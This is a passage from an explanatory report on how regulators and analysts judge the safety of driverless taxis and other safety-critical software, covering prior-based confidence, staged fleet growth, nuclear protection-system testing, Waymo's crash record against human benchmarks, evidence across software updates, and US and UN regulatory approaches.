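Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar checks and starting with the fraction that turned out to be as safe as their developers hoped. Failure-free simulation could then raise that figure, and caution about data quality could lower it. This is a sensible way to choose q for a well-understood type of machine with a long record.

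For driverless taxis, hardly any such history exists. An assessor would need about 3 billion failure-free miles from one earlier fleet to know that its rate was below 10^-9 per mile, and would need several such fleets to estimate what fraction meet that rate. A prior meant to replace a long test would therefore depend on even longer tests. Careful development does not guarantee a high q either. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

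The most promising source may be the separate safety system that Zhao and colleagues describe, which could be simple enough to check by conventional methods. A device that brakes for any large object straight ahead does not need to identify it. Bishop and colleagues find this convincing for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where few things can go wrong, but not for a car in city traffic, where danger can be hard to recognise and braking may not avoid it. They add that nobody can estimate how well a safety system works without considering the particular vehicle it protects.

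The result also depends on who chooses q. After 100 million clean miles, a company that started with a q of 0.9 would be at 96%, while a sceptical regulator who started with 0.5 would be at 71%. An auditor can't settle that disagreement by checking the mileage. But a regulator who lets a fleet onto the road must already have some confidence in it, and writing that confidence down as a number at least lets other people challenge it.

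### Growing a fleet in stages

A regulator may not need so much confidence at the start. When a new type of aircraft enters service, only a few are flying. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators then need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months. If those months pass safely, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet. This is called bootstrapping, because each stage of safe operation justifies the next.

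Bishop and colleagues worked out how large each step can be. They begin with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, and again assume the worst about everything else. To be 95% confident of no accident, an assessor who starts with even odds can extend operation by only a fifth at a time. A future period as long as the past one requires a prior of 0.82, and one five times as long requires 0.92. For a period 100 times as long, the prior must be about 0.95, which is already the confidence the assessor wants, so the safe record adds almost nothing.

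A growing fleet also uses up its allowance of further driving faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. If the safe record supports further driving of five times the past distance, the fleet reaches that limit when its total is six times the past distance, which happens after √6, or about 2.45, times the past period. One safe year therefore supports less than a year and a half of further driving.

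Bishop and colleagues give an example for early road tests in which a company has 80% prior confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. If it wants 90% confidence of having no accident in its next stretch of driving, that stretch can be up to three times the distance it has already driven safely. It can run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If it then stays at nine cars, its 13 car-months of safe driving support another 39, enough for a little over four months.

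The main weakness of the argument is that a short stage is likely to pass safely whether or not the vehicles are safe. A taxi fleet with five times the claimed rate of fatal crashes still has a 95% chance of driving its first million miles without one. A regulator who approves that stage keeps the expected number of deaths low but learns very little about the fatal crash rate. The regulator learns about the rate later, when the fleet is large and other road users bear most of the risk.

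The assumption that the rate could be zero also suits some vehicles much better than others. It might hold for a driverless truck in a closed mine. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues use it only as an approximation over a short early period, up to about 100 car-months in their example. Even an acceptable fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. A fleet with a rate of one per 100 million miles has a 10% chance of at least one fatal crash within 10 million miles, and a 50% chance within 70 million. Under this method, any accident removes all confidence, which is reasonable if the crash happens in the first 100,000 miles but not if it happens after 70 million. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the early period, when there should be no accidents, and the much later period, when there are enough to count.

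### Testing nuclear protection software

By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, engineers can still test a system to their reliability target if it acts rarely and each test is quick. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testing it to that target takes over a million years. For a system that receives one input a month, testing to the same target would take 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to run.

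The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency comes closer to this than almost any other safety-critical software. Real demands for a shutdown are rare, but engineers can simulate thousands. They model which accidents would require a shutdown and how often each would happen, then draw accidents at random from the model. For each one, they feed the system the temperatures and pressures its sensors would report and check whether it orders a shutdown. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, requires that these statistical tests reflect expected use, that no test affect another, and that a checker detect every failure. These conditions closely match the premises behind the 3/t rule.

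When the zero-failure formula is applied to tests instead of miles, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 divided by the number of tests. The protection system at Sizewell B, in Suffolk, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail on no more than one in 1,000, which is what the formula gives if every test succeeds. At Dungeness B, in Kent, engineers replacing a data processing system aimed to show only that the more critical parts of its software would fail less than once in 100 demands, for which 460 tests without a failure are enough.

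For the new reactors at Hinkley Point C, EDF and the designer AREVA first proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The regulator, ONR, asked them to define the programme more fully and to submit an analysis of the number of tests. By 2017 EDF planned to run 50,000 tests on the final release of the protection software, to reach 99% confidence, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If all 50,000 succeed, they will support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands. For a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once a year, that means at most one failed shutdown in 10,000 years on average.

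The university wrote its account to show the influence of its own research, but an ONR inspector backed its main point, calling the Bristol work a major factor in the decision to recommend statistical testing in the regulator's guidance. That guidance, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), is due for a major review in December 2026. The Bristol team had earlier tried the method on a turret control system that had already passed standard tests. The method found every fault the standard tests had found, and some new ones. British nuclear operators are now extending it to "smart" sensors, which contain software. The US nuclear regulator, NRC, sponsored a trial on a safety system at a test reactor in Idaho. The researchers took the simulated accidents for that trial from the plant's existing risk assessment.

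A British operator with 50,000 failure-free tests would still have only part of its safety case, because ONR also examines how the developers produced the software. The tests need checking too. ONR (2024) inspected the test arrangements for Hinkley Point C's protection system, including staff qualifications and configuration control of the test equipment, and was satisfied with them.

These targets are less strict than aviation's. A failure rate of one in 10,000 demands is acceptable for a reactor's protection software because demands are rare and the plant has other layers of defence. If the taxi company's emergency brake is allowed to fail on one in 1,000 of the occasions when a pedestrian steps out, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence. Those tests would be harder to design than a reactor's. Engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough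 to list its accidents and estimate how often each would happen, but nobody has such a list of the ways people step into a road. Each test would also have to show the taxi's cameras a street realistic enough to cause the mistakes that a real street would.

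## Operational data: comparing a deployed system with people

Once a company's driverless taxis are carrying passengers, analysts can compare their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company does not need a list of the ways people step into a road, because its taxis encounter them every day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the fullest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the safety data on its website.

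### How to build the comparison

The comparison needs crash counts and miles driven for both the taxis and human drivers. Most of the work is making sure that the two sets of figures cover the same things.

Crashes are harder to count than miles. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People seldom report such contacts to the police, so a comparison of all reported crashes would make almost any driverless fleet look much worse than human drivers. Waymo's analysts instead compare three outcomes that company and police records both capture fairly well: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes that caused serious injury or death. They count these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

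They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's records include every crash involving any of its vehicles, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make an average fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

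The human benchmark has to come from similar driving. Waymo uses police records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The benchmark depends heavily on location, with 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot match the time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

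The police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of the 82% it reports. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

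Finally, analysts calculate an interval for the ratio of the two crash rates to account for chance. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fleet's crash count, because the fleet may have only a few crashes, while people in large cities have thousands.

### Waymo's results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The taxis had significantly lower rates than human drivers for all three outcomes. Among the eleven crash types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the taxis' rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types was significantly more common for the taxis.

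Waymo has since driven almost five times as far. Its latest percentages imply roughly these counts over 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | People over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The first percentage is the least certain because it is based on only three serious crashes. A fleet with three such crashes could easily have a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, which would be a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The estimate has been fairly stable as the miles have accumulated. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and a 94% reduction three months later at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

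Figures for single cities need more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its taxis have had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a human rate for checking whether it is. The study counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the usual national figure of about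 one fatal crash per 100 million miles, partly because it counts a crash between two vehicles twice.

At this rate, people would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Whether the data show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate depends on how many of those three were fatal. If none was, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles by the zero-failure rule, half the human rate. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, still below the human rate, but two would raise it to 2.3, which is no longer below it.

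The conclusion is not settled, because a single crash could change it. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would need to drive roughly 900 million miles to have a four in five chance of showing that its rate was lower than the human rate. Reaching that total would take another three years at its present 4 million miles a week.

### Independent checks

Waymo accounted for unreported crashes by adding estimated crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and his colleagues removed minor crashes from the driverless total. They reduced 1,692 federal reports to 736 distinct crashes on public roads in which the automation was driving. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo taxis over 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles,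 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

The IIHS study and Waymo's website report almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, but the sources of that reduction are quite different. The rates below are per million miles, and the website's figures cover a longer period.

| City | People (IIHS) | Taxis (IIHS) | Reduction | People (Waymo) | Taxis (Waymo) | Reduction |
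|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 77% | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| All cities studied | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all the difference between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but far from all of it in San Francisco. The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's reflects the dense city streets where its taxis mostly drove. Waymo's benchmark is the closer match to its taxis' driving, but the gap shows how much a result for one city can depend on which streets the analyst chooses.

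Insurance claims don't depend on police records. In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine for property damage and two for injuries, as Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Those totals are 88% and 92% below what would be expected, based on insurers' records, for people driving in the same places. They are also 86% and 90% below the figures for people in recent car models, so better brakes and other modern equipment explain little of the gap. Claims are also a closer measure of fault than a count of all crashes. But two injury claims are very few, and that count alone would be consistent with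 a reduction of anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, rather than the number, so it needs no mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash reports from every operator into the categories used in a national sample of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes the analysis included. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

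Rear-end crashes gave the clearest result. When two human-driven cars are in a rear-end crash, one hits the other, so the ratio of hitting to being hit across all human drivers is exactly 1. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, which means they hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind.

That ratio alone could mean that driverless cars brake so abruptly that people keep running into them. The IIHS study makes this less likely, because it found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's taxis 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval for that estimate barely includes no difference. Unlike a crash rate, Jang's method doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a fleet that crashed ten times as often as people could still have an excellent mix of crash types.

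### Objections to the record

All these studies rely to some extent on Waymo. It supplies the mileage that both its own analysts and the IIHS use, and it writes the descriptions of its crashes. Waymo replies that federal law requires the crash reports, that it asks the police for their reports on serious crashes, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The insurance study offers some further reassurance because people with damaged cars have their own reasons to report the damage.

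Jang found signs that the wording of the operator's description affects how the language model classifies a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only seven. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description did not mention the airbag, and the model judged the crash too minor to report. This is a bigger problem for studies that rely on the descriptions than for Waymo's comparison, which takes injury and airbag data from separate fields of the form.

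The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Waymo defends including them by arguing that the comparison then measures the effect of replacing driving as it is now. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the taxis with either all drivers or only careful ones. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. Careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average rate to match the taxis. The injury record is therefore fairly good evidence even by Britain's stricter standard of careful driving, though it comes from American streets.

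Empty taxis also make the injury figures look better, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo taxis in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, and that empty vehicles explained about 42% of this gap. Empty vehicles cannot explain the 82% reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

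A low average crash rate can hide a specific failure. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Illegally passing a bus doesn't add to the crash count unless the taxi hits someone, and even then the effect on the average could be tiny. If one mile in 1,000 involves a stopped school bus, and a fault makes those miles 20 times as dangerous as an average mile, the fleet's overall crash rate would rise by only about 2%.

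Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data instead of a viral video or an isolated incident. That is a fair response to someone who uses one video to argue that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, but it doesn't address a regulator's request to fix a known fault. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still endanger children at bus stops.

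A category of crashes can also be too small to interpret. The IIHS study found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's website reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, based on five times the mileage and a benchmark weighted towards busier streets.

Waymo's record is also poor evidence about any other company. Chen and Shladover found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. They had only about 750,000 driverless miles from Cruise and a million from Waymo, but that was enough to show that two companies with similar permits, on the same streets, could have different records. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside those companies can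 calculate their crash rates. Jang's comparison covers all of them, but Waymo accounts for 79% of its driverless crashes from the years with human data.

Even for Waymo, success in one city only partly predicts success in the next. In the insurance paper, Jang modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. When estimating each city's crash rate, the model gave that city's own record a weight of 12% to 46% and took the rest from the other cities. An insurer setting a price for a new city would have no local record.

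### Safety drivers and disengagements

Before a company removes the driver, it usually tests its cars with a trained person ready to take over. Those supervised miles are poor evidence about driverless operation because they measure the software and the person together.

Waymo's own early testing shows how much a human operator can do to prevent crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. The study counted 47 collisions, 18 real and 29 simulated. The operators therefore prevented 62% of the crashes (29/47), and without them the cars would have crashed about 2.6 times as often. This estimate depends on whether the simulations correctly predicted what other drivers would have done. Still, it is a good reason to be careful with Chen and Shladover's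 finding that supervised cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, since either good software or mediocre software with alert supervisors could produce that result.

California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are times when a person takes over from the software or the software hands back control. A low count is weak evidence of good software because the count also depends on the roads, on how cautious the operators are and on which events the company decides to include. A company that tests in quiet suburbs may have one disengagement every 50,000 miles, while a better system in a crowded city centre has one every 5,000. A company can also lower its count by telling operators to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the testing more dangerous.

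A disengagement may have prevented a death or only a short delay, and the count alone doesn't show which. Crash data avoid part of this problem if analysts include crashes that follow a last-second takeover, as the IIHS researchers did.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of the American crash data in these studies come from the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Before then, the agency learned about crashes involving automation haphazardly, from journalists, the police or companies that volunteered the information. News reports are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only 75 automated-vehicle incidents from more than ten years in a database that relies on media coverage, with an average delay of 170 days. The federal order produced reports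 of 977 distinct incidents in three and a half years.

NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and it has had some success. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from June 2025, when the agency narrowed the rules, through December. The agency received another 787 reports about driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. NHTSA is preparing a proposal to make the reporting duty a permanent regulation.

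The order is less useful for measuring risk because it does not require companies to report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues point out that a count of incidents combines how dangerous a system is, how much people use it and how often people report problems. The 517 crashes could come from safe fleets that drove a lot or from dangerous ones that drove little. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the narrower 2025 rules would reduce the number of reports even if the driving stayed the same.

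The IIHS researchers want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also warn that reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

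### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors later closed the taxi business.

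Leaving the dragging out of the report would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the event counted as one injury crash either way. But it hid the fact that the car could drive off with a person trapped underneath, a hazard that every car running the same software might share. The report instead described a crash that another driver had started and that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid.

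Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read for their study contained redactions, and in some the company had blacked out the entire text, so an outsider would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

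## Whether evidence survives a software update

Suppose two taxi companies have each driven 300 million miles in the same cities without a fatal crash. The first has run the same software throughout. The second has retrained its software every week for six years, so its current version has driven only about a million miles. The first company can claim, with 95% confidence, that its taxis have at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The second company's claim depends on how many of the miles driven by earlier versions count as evidence about the current one.

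A strict regulator might count none of the miles driven before an update, because retraining can change how the system responds to any input. A million miles without a fatal crash would support a limit of only one fatal crash per 330,000 miles. But this rule penalises companies for fixing faults. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 driverless cars to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke (Carrier Management, 2026). The strict rule would have reset Zoox's record to zero, while a company that ignored the same fault would have kept its record.

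The company would prefer to count all 300 million miles, which support a claim about the average crash rate of all the versions it has released. That average is useful for judging the company, but it may not reveal a bad release, since even a very dangerous version would probably drive its million miles without a fatal crash.

### Discounting the old miles

The regulator could instead count a share of the old miles, if the company can show that the update made fatal crashes at most k times as frequent. If the new version's rate is above the limit p, the old version's rate must have been above p/k. The old version's chance of driving t miles without a fatal crash was then at most exp(−pt/k), which is also the chance of driving t/k clean miles at the limit itself. So each old mile counts as 1/k of a new one:

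miles that count = new miles + old miles / k

If an update could have doubled the rate, 300 million miles driven before it count as only 150 million. Small increases also add up when a company updates its software every week. The table assumes a million miles a week.

| Largest possible increase per update | Value of a year-old mile | Most miles the record can ever be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 11 million |
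| 5% | 8% | 21 million |
| 1% | 60% | 101 million |
| 0.3% | 86% | 334 million |

Only the last of these companies could reach 300 million miles, and it would need almost 15 years instead of six. The calculation is pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that every update could have made the taxis worse. The company can avoid the compounding by comparing this week's version with all the earlier ones, not just last week's. If it can show that this week's version is at most 10% worse than any of them, about 330 million miles are enough.

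A self-driving car company can't show that a software update hasn't made its cars less safe by counting fatal crashes. Even if the two versions were equally safe, it would take about 1,400 fatal crashes with each version to have a good chance of ruling out a 10% increase in the rate of fatal crashes. The company needs some other argument, perhaps from tests on more common events or from the nature of the change. That argument is fairly easy to make if the update corrects the map of one street, but much harder for a retrained model, which can improve on most inputs and still make new mistakes on a few.

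### Drift and wider use

The company with frozen software also has a problem, because the world around its taxis changes. Engineers call this drift. If electric scooters become common, software trained six years ago will encounter many more of them than it did in its early miles. Those miles are then weaker evidence about next year than recent ones, even though the software is identical. Testing a new version on old recordings can expose a bad update but not drift, which appears only in recent data.

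Companies also extend their services to new conditions. If the taxis start using freeways, their record on city streets still supports the claim about city streets, but the company needs new evidence for freeways, where failing to notice a stationary car is more likely to kill somebody.

Medical researchers have measured drift in models that nobody had altered. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop sudden kidney damage. They built the models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk itself. This error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the machine learning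 models. The researchers linked the growing error to changes in how common the injury was.

This kind of error matters if doctors act on the predicted risk. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk when only 6% of them now develop the injury. A hospital that treats everyone above 8% would treat the whole group, even though the group's actual risk is below that threshold. If the hospital monitored only how well the model ranked patients, it would not notice the error.

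### Approving a medical update in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can get permission for an update to a medical device before the update exists. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan cover:

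- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely effects.

If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. It has to choose its tests before it knows how the new version performs, so it can't pick whichever test the new version happens to pass.

The legal basis for predetermined change control plans is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added on 29 December 2022, according to Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*. FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices is final but advisory. The agency issued separate draft guidance for all devices in August 2024 and listed the final version among its priorities in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

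Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. A later study covering 2023 to 2025, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers had no plan. Its authors considered this a "missed opportunity". Some of these manufacturers may not have planned a major update, or may not have known early enough what they would want to change.

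Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

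Testing each version against the original targets prevents small losses from adding up. If the developers compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points.

Under such a plan, the manufacturer hardly needs the old version's record, because diagnostic errors, unlike fatal crashes, are common enough that it can collect sufficient new evidence for each update. If the old and new versions both detect 90% of cases, testing each on about 450 patients with the disease gives an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has not fallen by more than five percentage points.

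A change control plan does not deal with drift, because it covers only changes the manufacturer makes. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that FDA's separate 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in the data after approval. The agency is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.

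### Reporting under UN Regulation No. 185

The new UN regulation on automated driving depends more on evidence gathered after approval. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their systems perform in use, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

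Draft guidance on the regulation includes reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical. A badly chosen threshold could leave the most dangerous failures unreported. For example, if manufacturers had to report a near miss only when the car braked hard, they would not have to report one in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian and never braked.

The regulation is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The guidance may not be ready when it takes effect, because the UN forum expects to consider adopting the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance will not add duties, but until it is final,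 manufacturers and authorities may disagree about which occurrences to report.

### Zoox's adjustable permission

The United States is not a party to that agreement, though it voted for a companion global regulation. Its new approach applies to vehicles that need an exemption from federal equipment standards. In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions to such exemptions, and any it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. The agency found that fixed conditions did not suit automated cars, which may start at low speed in one small area and later do much more.

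An exemption can now require the company to follow an "operational authorisation", which NHTSA can revise without reopening the exemption. The first authorisation takes effect with the exemption and sets the initial operating conditions. The company can later ask to add places or capabilities. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* says the agency will publish each authorisation when it is issued. The guidance also allows anyone to petition the agency to change or end an exemption.

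Zoox was the first company to receive such an exemption. NHTSA (2026) exempted its car from parts of eight standards, including those for mirrors, brakes and windscreen wipers, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy the legal maximum of 2,500 cars in each of the two years. It must report problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where the cars operate. NHTSA will adjust the conditions according to how the cars behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

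This gives NHTSA more choices than leaving an exemption alone or ending it. If the cars had trouble at night, for example, the agency could restrict them to daylight. But its notice describes widening permissions in far more detail than narrowing them. On narrowing, the agency writes little more than that conditions may need to change "as safety issues arise". The guidance does not specify the incident-free mileage required for a wider permission or the crash rate that would lead the agency to withdraw one.

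The guidance also does not settle how many miles from earlier software versions count. It suggests that applicants describe how far they have tested the automated driving system "or a substantially similar" one, including earlier generations, and explain how they control software updates. But it does not define "substantially similar" or provide a method for discounting an earlier version's miles. The company that retrains every week could therefore submit all 300 million miles, and NHTSA would have to decide how much weight to give them.

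### The public as test subjects

Approving a car before there is good evidence about how it drives makes the public part of the test, including pedestrians, who can't opt out as passengers can. Peter Kurdock, of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that Zoox had offered promises with "no data behind" them (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Morrison argued that the car's equipment was better than the standards required, but added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would work properly.

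A common reply is that only large-scale use can reveal the rarest failures. This is true of the fatal crash rate, since no company can drive hundreds of millions of miles in private. It is also a reason to monitor every approved fleet, because without monitoring the public would face the same danger and nobody would learn from it. The main disagreement is over how much evidence a regulator should demand before approving a fleet.

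Monitoring the fatal crash rate is a slow way to protect people, because it reveals a dangerous fleet only after fatal crashes have happened. Suppose a fleet claims one fatal crash per 100 million miles, drives 50 million miles in its first year, and must stop after its third fatal crash. A fleet exactly at the claimed rate would have only a 1.4% chance of being stopped that year. A fleet five times as dangerous would have a 46% chance, so it would probably still be running at the end of the year.

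NHTSA's cap on Zoox also limits the danger less than it might seem to. If 5,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 250 million miles. At five times the claimed rate of fatal crashes, they would have about 12 a year.

Monitoring for particular hazards works much faster, because one incident can expose a fault that every car in the fleet shares. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency treated this as a basic shortcoming in the technology, not a rare edge case.

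These incidents weaken the usual reply. Use on public roads revealed the pattern, but fires and ambulances are familiar hazards, and a company could have tested with smoke, flares and cones on a closed track before carrying any passengers. The need to discover the rarest failures justifies exposing the public only to failures that nobody could reasonably have tested for in advance.

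## Trials before approval

A company can look for many of these failures in a trial before approval. A trial is planned use of a product under a written protocol. The protocol fixes the users, the conditions, the outcomes to measure and the standard for success before anyone sees a result, so the company can't choose afterwards whichever outcome makes the product look best.

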